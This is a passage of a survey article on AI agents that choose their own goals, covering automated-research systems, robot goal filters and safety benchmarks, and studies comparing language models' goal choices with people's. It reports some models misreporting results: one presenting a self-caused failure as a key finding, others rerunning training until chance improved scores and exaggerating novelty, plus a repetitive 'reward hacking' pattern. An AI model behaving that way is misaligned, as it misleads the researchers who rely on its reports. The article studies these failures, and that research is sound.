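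$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has visited the branch, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count for the hypothesis above it and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. The size of a surprise doesn't affect the score.

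Like learning progress, Bayesian surprise rewards a change in the learner and not just a large error. But the model's weights stay fixed, and its beliefs change only because the results are in its prompt. Bayesian surprise is also a knowledge-based signal, like the curious arm's prediction errors. Unlike the arm, AutoDiscovery represents its goals, because it writes down a hypothesis and tests it.

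AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods when each was limited to 500 hypotheses per dataset across 21 datasets. Agarwal and colleagues then asked people with graduate degrees in science and engineering to rate hypotheses from four of the datasets, and compared Bayesian surprise with asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

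| What the search rewarded | People found it surprising | People found it interesting | People found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring how much a model's beliefs change works far better than asking the model whether it is surprised. But people found the resulting hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search. Surprise and value may also be different, so that the method finds surprises without finding better questions.

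A weak experiment can also produce a surprise. More of the model's surprises involved rejecting a hypothesis than accepting one, and a small dataset can easily fail to show a real effect. Outright mistakes seem to be rare, at least in simple analyses. Reviewers judged about 98% of a sample of 175 experiments on one dataset to be valid and correctly programmed.

### An experimenter without a language model

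CARL comes from the older tradition. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train it to create and steer patterns in Lenia, a simulated world whose patterns can look like living cells. The team includes Oudeyer and uses "autotelic" in the same sense as his group's survey.

Lenia is a grid of cells with values from 0 to 1. At each step, every cell computes a weighted average $u$ of the values around it and changes by $0.1 \times \varphi(u)$, where

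$$\varphi(u) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{(u - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

The cell grows by 0.1 if $u$ equals $\mu$ and shrinks by nearly 0.1 if $u$ is far from $\mu$. $\sigma$ sets how close $u$ must be to $\mu$ for the cell to grow. Some patterns, called solitons, hold together under this rule and may glide across the grid indefinitely. Randomly changing just a few cells can change a soliton's direction, dissolve it, make it spread over the whole grid or transform it into a different soliton.

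CARL samples a goal at the start of each attempt. At every step, it observes the grid and raises or lowers the values of a few cells, and then the world updates. CARL learned to create stable solitons under many versions of the rule, and did so more often than simpler methods. It also learned to change the direction of existing solitons with few interventions. People could guide a soliton through a maze by giving directions to a trained agent.

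CARL can't state a hypothesis, and its goals are limited to patterns in one kind of world. But its experiments change its weights, so it gets better at experimenting, and it can intervene while an experiment is running. AutoDiscovery can describe almost any relationship in its data in words, but it can't collect new data. After 500 experiments, any improvement in how it designs them comes only from what is in its prompt.

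| System | What people fix | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | The two models, the format of a task and the first examples | What to test, how hard to make it and how to score it |
| The AI Scientist | A research area or theme, and sometimes starting code | The idea, the experiments and the conclusions |
| Kosmos | The objective and the dataset | The analyses, the literature searches and when to stop |
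| AutoDiscovery | The dataset, the measure of surprise and the number of hypotheses | The hypotheses and how to test them |
| CARL | The simulated world, the kinds of goal and the reward | A goal for each attempt, and where to intervene |

The language models also receive instructions about what kind of researcher to be. AutoDiscovery's prompt describes a "curious researcher" and calls for creative experiments that need not follow from previous ones. Some of the apparent curiosity may therefore come from the prompt.

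### How good are the questions?

Most of these systems used models that are now old, so newer tests are a better guide to what current models can do. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

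In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A system that seeks surprising results would be especially prone to this kind of error, because broken experiments often produce them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test in which Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work. None met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

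Epoch also tested whether models could invent something new when people had set the target. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to devise a new training method, then compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). After allowing for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method achieved none of it.

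Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't match it, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more favourable results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception in language models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents. But people had chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks that measured them. The human researchers also had at most eight hours each, while Epoch's agents were compared with a finished research paper.

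*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) comes closest to separating the choice of a question from the work of answering it. It compares AI proposals with published research by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Hall and Myers also mention other analyses, according to which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The findings may not conflict, because choosing the next experiment is a different skill from choosing a question worth studying. Progress on a fixed problem also gives a model much clearer feedback about the experiment than about the question.

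## Limiting and shaping the goals an agent can set

An agent that chooses its own goals can choose useless or harmful ones. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argue that open-ended systems, which keep producing new things without a fixed end point, pose their own safety problem because people build them to get results that nobody foresaw, and such results are hard to check for in advance. Restricting the system to predictable results would make it safer but remove much of the reason for building it.

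Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* that most such robots have learned in simple laboratories, where there is little to do. In a home, a curious robot might search someone's bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room. It might also spend its time on skills its owner will never need. Sigaud and colleagues add that an agent that decided what to do without any regard for people's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous.

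One reply is that nobody has to foresee every goal, because a person or a program can examine each goal when the agent proposes it. People could also influence which goals the agent chooses, as Sigaud and colleagues want teachers to do. Or the agent could be free to pursue its own goals in a place where it can't do much damage. These approaches act on different parts of the autotelic loop.

### Goals an agent cannot represent

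The earliest place to intervene is the goal space. The arm in CURIOUS could aim to push or stack a cube, but it could not represent the goal of hitting a person, so it needed no filter to block that goal.

Limiting the goals an agent can set does not prevent side effects. If a robot arm's goal is to move a cube to the edge of a table and a glass is in the way, the arm can succeed by sweeping the glass onto the floor, because success depends only on the cube. A robot could also enter a forbidden room on the way to a harmless goal.

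Larger goal spaces offer less protection. A robot whose goals are camera images, like the one Nair and colleagues built, could aim to recreate any scene that resembles its past experience, including one with a broken glass. A robot that states its goals in language can set itself almost any goal a person could ask for. Designers who want that range need another way to exclude bad goals.

### AutoRT's robot constitution

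*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's system for using written rules to screen goals that a language model proposes for real robots. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts. The models are now old, but Google DeepMind has continued to work on written rules for robots.

A robot drives to a place with objects. An image-processing model describes the scene and names five objects in it. A language model receives this description and a list of rules, called the robot constitution, and proposes tasks. In a second pass, a language model receives the rules again, along with a summary of the ways to control the robot: a person with a remote control, a simple grasping script or a trained policy. For each task, it picks one of these or gives a reason to reject the task. The program then chooses at random among the accepted tasks.

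The constitution begins with rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Its safety rules discourage tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. Other rules describe the robot's physical limits, to exclude tasks that need two arms or involve heavy objects.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsafe or impossible for the robot. The filter rejected 17 of them, along with 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. The 14 bad tasks that passed the filter were all meant for remote control, where the prompt was written to encourage variety, for instance by ruling out simple picking and placing. The human operators refused to do them. This is small but direct evidence that asking for more diverse goals can let more bad ones through.

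Ahn and colleagues also set up five difficult scenes containing people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals. The table shows what share of the tasks left after filtering were safe and feasible.

| Prompt for proposing tasks | No filter | Filter without the rules | Filter with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to produce unsafe tasks | 27% | 26% | 87% |
| Without the rules | 18% | 15% | 57% |
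| With the rules | 70% | 67% | 83% |

Asking a model to screen tasks without giving it the rules didn't help. The rules helped a lot at either stage, but even with rules at both, five of the 30 accepted tasks were unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues concluded that such a system still needs some human supervision.

### Safe goals in an unsafe order

AutoRT's filter checks one short task at a time, but an agent pursues many goals in a row. Suppose a kitchen robot can combine five verbs with twenty objects. This gives 100 one-step goals, such as "empty the pan" and "heat the pan". Any goal can follow any other, or itself, so there are 10,000 ordered pairs and a million sequences of three. A person who spent ten seconds on each, without a break, would need 17 minutes to check the single goals, 28 hours for the pairs, and nearly four months for the sequences of three.

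Heating a pan and emptying one are each harmless. Heating a pan of soup and then emptying it is ordinary cooking, but doing the same things in reverse order could start a fire. A filter that permanently approves or bans individual goals can prevent this only by banning one of the two. Banning "heat the pan" would remove 199 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of goals to prevent one dangerous pair.

A better filter would check each goal against the current state of the kitchen and reject "heat the pan" whenever the pan is empty. It would not need a list of pairs. AutoRT does something like this, because it proposes tasks from a fresh description of the scene. But a camera can't show whether a covered pan is empty, and a short description may leave out the pan. Some harms also build up gradually. A filter that receives only the latest scene might approve each step as a robot stacks ten boxes in front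 of a fire exit.

### What the rules mean

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the rules by generating them from examples. Their software adds a hazard, such as a chainsaw, to an ordinary photograph. A model then generates good and bad instructions for the scene and writes rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A further step merges the rules and removes duplicates and conflicts.

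Another process involves finding situations where a rule gives the wrong result and amending the rule. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could prevent it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm.

The researchers compared 339 constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of safety questions based on images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. They measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. In a second condition, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still follow its constitution strictly.

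| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| What a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

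The paper's best result, 84.3%, averages the two conditions for the longest constitution in the table. In normal use, that constitution improved agreement by only about four points over no rules. Rules mattered much more when the researchers had reversed the model's values, although the comparison is uneven because a model without rules had nothing to follow. Longer constitutions tended to be more robust, probably because they were more specific. A rule about being a good person relies on the model's own judgment of what is good, which a robot doesn't need in order to obey a rule against leaving a fenced area.

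Ten rounds of amendments raised the average score of one generated set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 81.3%, but lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Even specific rules can be ambiguous. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as unacceptable because it classed the banana as a fragile item. It also flagged cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana case a failure of common sense, but the egg case a moral question on which people disagree. Better wording also can't make up for missing information. For example, rules can't stop a robot from delivering a bomb disguised as a cake if the robot has no way to detect the bomb.

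Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading models of September 2025 on ASIMOV-2.0, a successor benchmark. Three of the largest models identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92% of the time on average. A goal filter's task is closer to judging whether an action would make an injury more or less likely, and the top models did this correctly only 74% of the time. The researchers also gave models a robot's physical limits, such as the most it could lift, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models, which are easier to run on a robot, generally did worse.

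Google DeepMind has since extended the tests. In July 2026 it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model will refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November and tests resistance to jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its model Gemini 4 Argon (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

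High jailbreak resistance matters for robots that take instructions, but it is weaker evidence of safety in robots that set their own goals, because these robots can propose a harmful goal without anyone trying to trick them. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) concludes that robots in specialized workplaces need safety knowledge specific to the setting as well as general good sense.

### Giving a robot a purpose

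A robot that avoids harmful goals can still waste time on useless ones. Baldassarre and colleagues propose giving it a "purpose", which is a representation of what its designer or user wants. The robot turns the purpose into a "desire", an internal description that applies in any surroundings, and then into a goal specific to where it is. For example, the desire might be to have fruit sorted into containers, and the goal in a particular kitchen might be to have apples in the basket and pears in the bowl.

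Either step can go wrong. The robot may form a desire that doesn't match the purpose, or it may have the right desire but link it to the wrong arrangement of objects. If the purpose and the desire are both expressed in ordinary language, they can be the same sentence, but the user and the robot may still connect its words to different things.

A purpose can leave the robot a lot of choice. A user might want it to learn everything it can do with fruit before deciding what to ask for. In simplified form, the robot then tries to maximize its average competence,

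$$\frac{1}{|G_P|}\sum_{g \in G_P} C(g),$$

where $G_P$ is the set of goals that fit the purpose and $C(g)$ is the robot's competence at goal $g$.

Purposes can also be negative. In an imagined scenario in the paper, a user wants a robot to visit a person during the day. The robot also visits at night, because nothing discourages it. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for visiting at night and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night. A robot that does both in one night scores at most −10 + 1 = −9. Because the values are added, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty. The paper's alternative is a strict order of priority, in which the robot has to satisfy its safety desires before it pursues others. This prevents such trade-offs, but a robot that can never be sure an action is safe might do nothing.

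Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a simple version of the idea on a simulated arm with three coloured cubes and two boxes. The user states a purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects. Image-recognition software lists the objects in view, and a language model picks the relevant ones. The arm then starts near one of these, and its reward for exploring is the sum of three equally weighted parts:

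$$r = \text{novelty} + \text{near} + \text{lifted}$$

"Near" is 1 if the gripper is within 15 centimetres of the object, and "lifted" is 1 if the object has risen at least 5 centimetres. Otherwise they are 0. The arm also practises recreating images from its memory, so exploring near the blue cube gives it more goals that involve the cube.

The arm did better with the cube named in its purpose than two systems without a purpose did. It also learned to put that cube in a box, which the other systems hadn't started to learn, but it lost some skill on unrelated tasks. The experiments used only three training runs for each purpose and no physical robot.

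Narrowing an agent's goals can help it reach harder ones when time is limited, apparently because it removes distractions. But restrictions seem to hurt when they block useful practice. In Craftax, for example, a strict rule about prerequisites kept agents from practising many achievements.

AutoRT's users could steer its goals by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a request for gardening tasks. This raised the share of relevant tasks from 28% to 61%, while the share of feasible tasks fell from 83% to 77%.

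None of these methods is a good way to exclude dangerous goals, because changing the odds makes a goal rare without ruling it out. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing a certain goal on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Over 77,000 attempts, as many as AutoRT made, it would choose that goal about 77 times.

### Teaching an agent while it plays

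People can influence an agent's goals as it learns, instead of stating a purpose at the start. Sigaud and colleagues model this on guided play, in which an adult helps a child explore without dictating each step. The adult draws the child's attention to a worthwhile goal, keeps her from giving up, and favours tasks she can manage with help but not yet alone. For a machine, people's instructions, demonstrations and reactions would change either the goals it can represent or how likely it is to choose them.

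Sigaud and colleagues list 19 features of such teaching. In 2021, they judged that IMAGINE fully supported five of them. Another agent, GANGSTR, supported eleven when they trained it with a tutoring method called Help Me Explore. Neither agent could ask questions or tell the teacher what it had understood, which is one of the listed features. This matters for safety because a teacher can't correct a goal she doesn't know about. A language-model agent can easily describe its goal, but the description may be wrong.

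Human attention is also limited. Sigaud and colleagues note that it is too much work for a teacher to constantly monitor an agent and supply it with new tasks. In AutoRT, each person supervised three to five mobile robots, and people controlled the robots in only about 3,000 of the 77,000 attempts. The operators caught bad tasks that the filter had missed, but they could not have carried out every task themselves.

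### Limiting the world

The last option is to restrict where an agent can act and what it can affect. Ahn and colleagues set boundaries on where each robot could drive and added conventional robot safety controls, because language models are not guaranteed to be safe. Cloos and colleagues ran their Eko agents in a contained world, without access to the internet, the simulator's source code or other runs.

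This is the most direct answer to Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman's argument, because designers only need to know what the agent can affect and don't have to predict its goals. But the boundary has to contain the agent, and people may still cross it from outside. Google DeepMind's robot models are designed to stop work when someone enters the robot's operating area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is not a guaranteed safety system.

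A contained world also limits what an agent can discover, and what it learns there may not be safe elsewhere. On Eko's island, throwing a rock as hard as possible was a useful way to make new cubes and endangered nobody, but the same behavior could injure someone in a place with people.

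## How language models' choice of goals compares with people's

Engineers built robots that followed learning progress years before anyone had shown that people do something similar. Some later systems, such as OMNI, also assume that language models can predict what people find interesting. Since 2021, researchers have examined both ideas with games in which players choose what to work on.

### People who follow their own progress

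In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues studied 382 people playing an online guessing game. On each turn, a player chose one of four families of monsters, saw one monster from it, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, a single feature, such as the size of a monster's flame, determined the food. In the second, another feature also varied but made no difference. In the third, the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the answer was random and so impossible to learn.

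Players took 15 compulsory turns with each family, then made 250 free choices. They earned one dollar however well they did. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. These players chose the random family 37% of the time. The other 186 could choose what they liked, and they chose the easiest family most often (33%). Even so, 52 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those told to expect a test.

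To find out what guided the choices, the researchers gave each activity $i$ a value,

$$U_i = w_{\text{PC}} \times \text{PC}_i + w_{\text{LP}} \times \text{LP}_i,$$

where PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 tries and LP is the change between the earlier and later tries among those 15. They fitted the two weights separately for each player. For more than 70% of players in each group, the formula with both terms described the choices better than either term alone, even after a penalty for the extra weight.

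Players who followed progress also did better. Of those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to activities they were bad at. Many in the second group drifted towards the random family, a mistake that following learning progress is supposed to prevent. But players' weights on progress averaged close to zero and varied widely, so some seem to have moved towards activities on which they were improving and others away from them.

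In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues also found that people stayed longer with an activity while they were making progress, and chose the next one partly by how much progress they expected. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) reported a similar pattern in 102 four-year-olds who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. It is less clear which version of learning progress people use. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for the absolute version and call for new experiments to distinguish between the definitions.

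### Progress before the first success

Someone trying combinations on a lock one by one has a success rate of zero until they find the right one. By the usual formula they make no progress, even though each failure rules out a combination. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this hidden progress "latent learning progress" and describe a game they designed to separate it from progress measured by success rate.

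In the game, 175 university students played apprentice alchemists who could brew six potions. Each potion had one correct recipe, a sequence of two or four different ingredients from a set of four. This gave 12 possible recipes for each of the four short potions and 24 for each of the two long ones. Some recipes were related. For example, one long recipe consisted of two short ones in a row.

The students first practised each potion twice. They then made 144 attempts at potions of their own choice, and after each attempt the flask either filled or stayed empty. Finally, they took a surprise test in which they had to brew each potion four times without feedback. They received no reward for learning the recipes.

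The researchers measured latent learning progress as

$$\text{LLP} = 1 - \frac{\text{different recipes tried}}{\text{possible recipes}}$$

until the player found the recipe, and as 0 afterwards. Despite its name, this number falls as the player gets closer. After nine different failures with a short potion it is $1 - 9/12 = 0.25$, while ordinary learning progress is still zero.

A formula that combined past success with latent progress described the students' choices best. Its average weight across students was 0.63, compared with 0.12 for a formula that used ordinary progress instead. Students tended to choose potions they had mostly failed to make but whose recipes they had nearly worked out.

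Ordinary progress had little chance to matter in the game, because a recipe that works once always works. A student who simply stayed with each potion until solving it might also appear to be tracking latent progress. Accounting for a tendency to repeat choices improved the fit but didn't change the main result.

The students played in very different ways. The largest group, of 75, averaged 86% on the test. A group of eight kept returning to a few potions they had already solved, and got 67% of their own attempts right but only 46% of the test.

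### Language models in the same game

For *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues turned the game into text and gave it to five language models. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. Each model played 50 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of the original 175 students. Every prompt contained the rules and a record of the model's earlier attempts, so that it could learn from them. In the free-choice phase, the researchers asked the model which potion it would like to create.

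To measure how widely a player spread these choices, the researchers used entropy,

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of choices that went to potion $g$. A player who chooses all six equally often scores $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, the highest possible value. Half the choices for one potion and a tenth for each of the others gives 1.50. A player who chooses one potion 140 times and another four times scores only 0.13.

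| Player | Correct while learning | Correct in the test | Repeated the previous goal | Goal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 and Qwen typically found the recipe for one short potion and kept brewing it, so they succeeded often but learned little. Both models had a median test score of about 0.17, which is the score expected from someone who knows one recipe out of six. Learning progress can't explain their choices, because there is no more progress to make on a potion once it is solved.

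Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. The term seems a little harsh, since the prompt never asked the models to learn every recipe. Eight of the students (about 5%) played in much the same way, whereas most runs of GPT-5 hardly ever changed potion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but much less successful. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. In at least half of the runs, it failed all 144 attempts, even though no potion had more than 24 possible recipes. Its answers were in the correct format, so a technical fault is an unlikely explanation.

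Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It repeated potions about as often as they did and shared their preference for short recipes. After solving the recipes, many people cycled through the potions, apparently to rehearse them, and Gemini often did this too. But it learned far more than most people and spread its choices somewhat less evenly. Centaur switched potions often and learned little, despite its training on human behaviour.

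People also searched more systematically, for example by trying the first ingredient with the second, then with the third, then with the fourth. They made such moves 13 times per game on average, while no model averaged more than four. Searching this way saves people from remembering every failure. The models had a written record instead, but shortening it didn't make them more systematic. Models can also search inefficiently when the question is fixed. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports that some leading models came close to adults' accuracy at identifying which objects caused an effect, but often tested them less efficiently.

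In the final test, runs of the same model were much more alike than people were. The standard deviation was 0.32 for people and at most 0.12 for any model. This is a problem for researchers who want to replace human participants with language models, because 50 runs of one model don't represent 50 different people. During learning, however, the scores of GPT-5 and Qwen varied more than people's, probably because they depended so much on whether a run found its one recipe early.

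### Reasoning, roles and different wording

The researchers then asked three of the models to reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice.

| Model | Test score, direct answer | Test score, with reasoning | Entropy, direct answer | Entropy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

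Reasoning helped all three models find recipes, but it didn't make all of them explore more. With reasoning, GPT-5 was right in 99% of its own attempts and switched potions even less often. Qwen repeated its previous choice 69% of the time instead of 94%, though it still learned much less than people. Molinaro and colleagues say that reasoning had little effect overall, which understates the change in Qwen.

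Telling the models to respond like a university student earning course credit barely affected GPT-5 or Qwen. The same instruction led Gemini to cycle through all the potions about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

Another version replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and a third replaced both potions and ingredients with invented words. GPT-5 still fixed on one goal in both. Claude's success rate during learning rose from 7% to 45% with acrobatic moves, although the underlying puzzle was the same. Gemini's entropy fell to 1.02 in that version, so its resemblance to people may depend partly on the story around the task. This is hard to judge because no people played the reworded versions.

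The researchers also let GPT-5.4 use a copy of the students' website, to check whether the text format caused the differences. The model often repeated the same goal with the same ingredients even after failing, and only 27% of its attempts succeeded.

A second game tested how long players stick with a goal. Players filled a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and lost the contents if they switched to another animal. People tend to stay with their first choice even after switching becomes the better option. Gemini and Qwen persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude switched in only ten of 40 runs, and only once in each, while Centaur switched too readily. But players had instructions to score as many points as possible, so the animals were sub-goals of an assigned goal. Gemini may also have learned from the original human study's results in training, since they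 were public.

### Goals that people and GPT-4o make up

The potion game offers six ready-made goals, so it can't show what kinds of goal a player would invent. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 176 people a list of ordinary living-room items and asked them to make up at least three tasks to pass the time, each with a goal and a scoring system. GPT-4o received the same request. In one condition, its prompt also included a particular participant's values and thinking style.

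People's tasks were fairly evenly divided among physical, household and mental or artistic activities. When GPT-4o was given the personal profiles, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic, and 5% involved relaxation or household activities, compared with 32% of people's. About one in ten of its tasks involved music, compared with one in a hundred of people's. When another person was in the room, 58% of people's tasks were for more than one player, such as a pillow fight. GPT-4o proposed far fewer of these.

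People who valued openness to change invented tasks that others rated as more novel and more fun. GPT-4o's tasks did not show this pattern when it was given the same information about values. Overall, though, the 75 raters, who didn't know where each task came from, found GPT-4o's tasks more fun and more novel than people's.

This comparison may favor the model, because the raters saw only the first task it wrote for each profile but every task that people wrote, including any they added just to reach three. The raters also judged descriptions of the tasks without trying them. Still, a model can evidently propose goals that appeal to people but differ from the ones they would have set themselves.

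### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared people with reinforcement-learning agents in Crafter, the game that ELLM's agents also played. In their 2025 preprint, they analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older, who played for up to 20 minutes without a score or stated objective. The agents learned over a million steps, and none was a language model or represented goals. Some received rewards for novelty or variety, and others for the game's achievements.

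The adults explored better than the novelty-seeking agents on every measure. The agents needed more than 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar levels. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had already played Minecraft.

The researchers also examined three quantities that designers use to make agents curious. One is entropy, calculated as in the potion game but over the situations a player encounters instead of the goals. Another is information gain, which here measures how new a player's experiences are on average. The third is empowerment, or how much a player's choice of action controls what happens next:

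$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $I$ measures how much knowing the action $A$ reduces uncertainty about the next situation $S'$. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If they all lead to the same result, it is zero.

In the preprint, people who got further in the game had higher entropy and empowerment, but information gain was not consistently linked with progress. The published version reports that all three were positively linked with progress, although the link with information gain was weaker in children. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that explorers do best to seek new situations first and control later.

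These links don't show what motivated anyone. The researchers calculated all three quantities from what players had done, and a player who makes more tools will encounter more situations and have more ways to affect them, whatever the player is trying to do.

The evidence on goals comes from what players said to themselves. About 21% of the children's remarks stated a goal, such as needing meat, compared with 10% of the adults'. Children who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8), while asking questions was not linked to achievements. This fits Vygotsky's account of private speech, but the finding is based on only ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues say it needs confirmation in a larger study.

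### When a difference from people matters

The potion game is a narrow test, with six goals, no consequences and nothing to do except brew. Stronger models have since superseded those in the main experiment, and GPT-5 ran at minimum reasoning effort. Newer agents have shown more variety in richer surroundings. On the island built by Cloos and colleagues, agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 pursued many different projects, and a picture in Wright's article shows that one spelled out its name in blocks. But the model, the world and the instructions all differed from those in the potion game, so it isn't clear which of them led to the greater variety.

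The potion game does not directly test the assumption behind OMNI, which uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. In the game, a model picks the potion it would like to make. It might correctly predict that a person would tire of brewing one potion and still choose that potion every time. The instruction to respond like a student was closer to a request for a prediction, and GPT-5 still repeated its previous choice 95% of the time. A better test would be to have models predict which potion a particular student chose next.

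Molinaro and colleagues point out that matching people isn't always desirable. In the fishing game, it would mean copying a known mistake. People may rehearse recipes they have already solved because they forget them, but forgetting is less of a concern for an agent with a complete written record.

How much the differences matter depends on what the model is for. Gemini's near-perfect test scores are an error if it is standing in for human participants in a study, because students averaged 0.64, but they are desirable if it is meant to learn as much as it can. GPT-5's tendency to keep brewing one potion is a poor result for either purpose.

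## Whether the projects of agents without a task fit the autotelic model

Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, gave language models no goals, unlike the potion game, which offered them six, and recorded what they did. Some of his agents invented projects that resemble those of an autotelic agent. Comparing these agents with the classical loop one part at a time makes the resemblance easier to judge.

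### Ten cycles without a task

Szeider's agents could write, read, search and delete notes in a small database, and send messages to a human operator who normally only replied. They couldn't run code. Whenever an agent finished a response, the software started another cycle, and the response became a private note for that cycle. The agent had no way to stop. It received its full message history in each cycle, so it didn't need its notes to remember what it was doing.

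The main instruction was "You have no external task and can do what you want." The rest of the prompt was less neutral, since Szeider also wrote that the agent was designed for continuous exploration and "must proactively choose what to explore".

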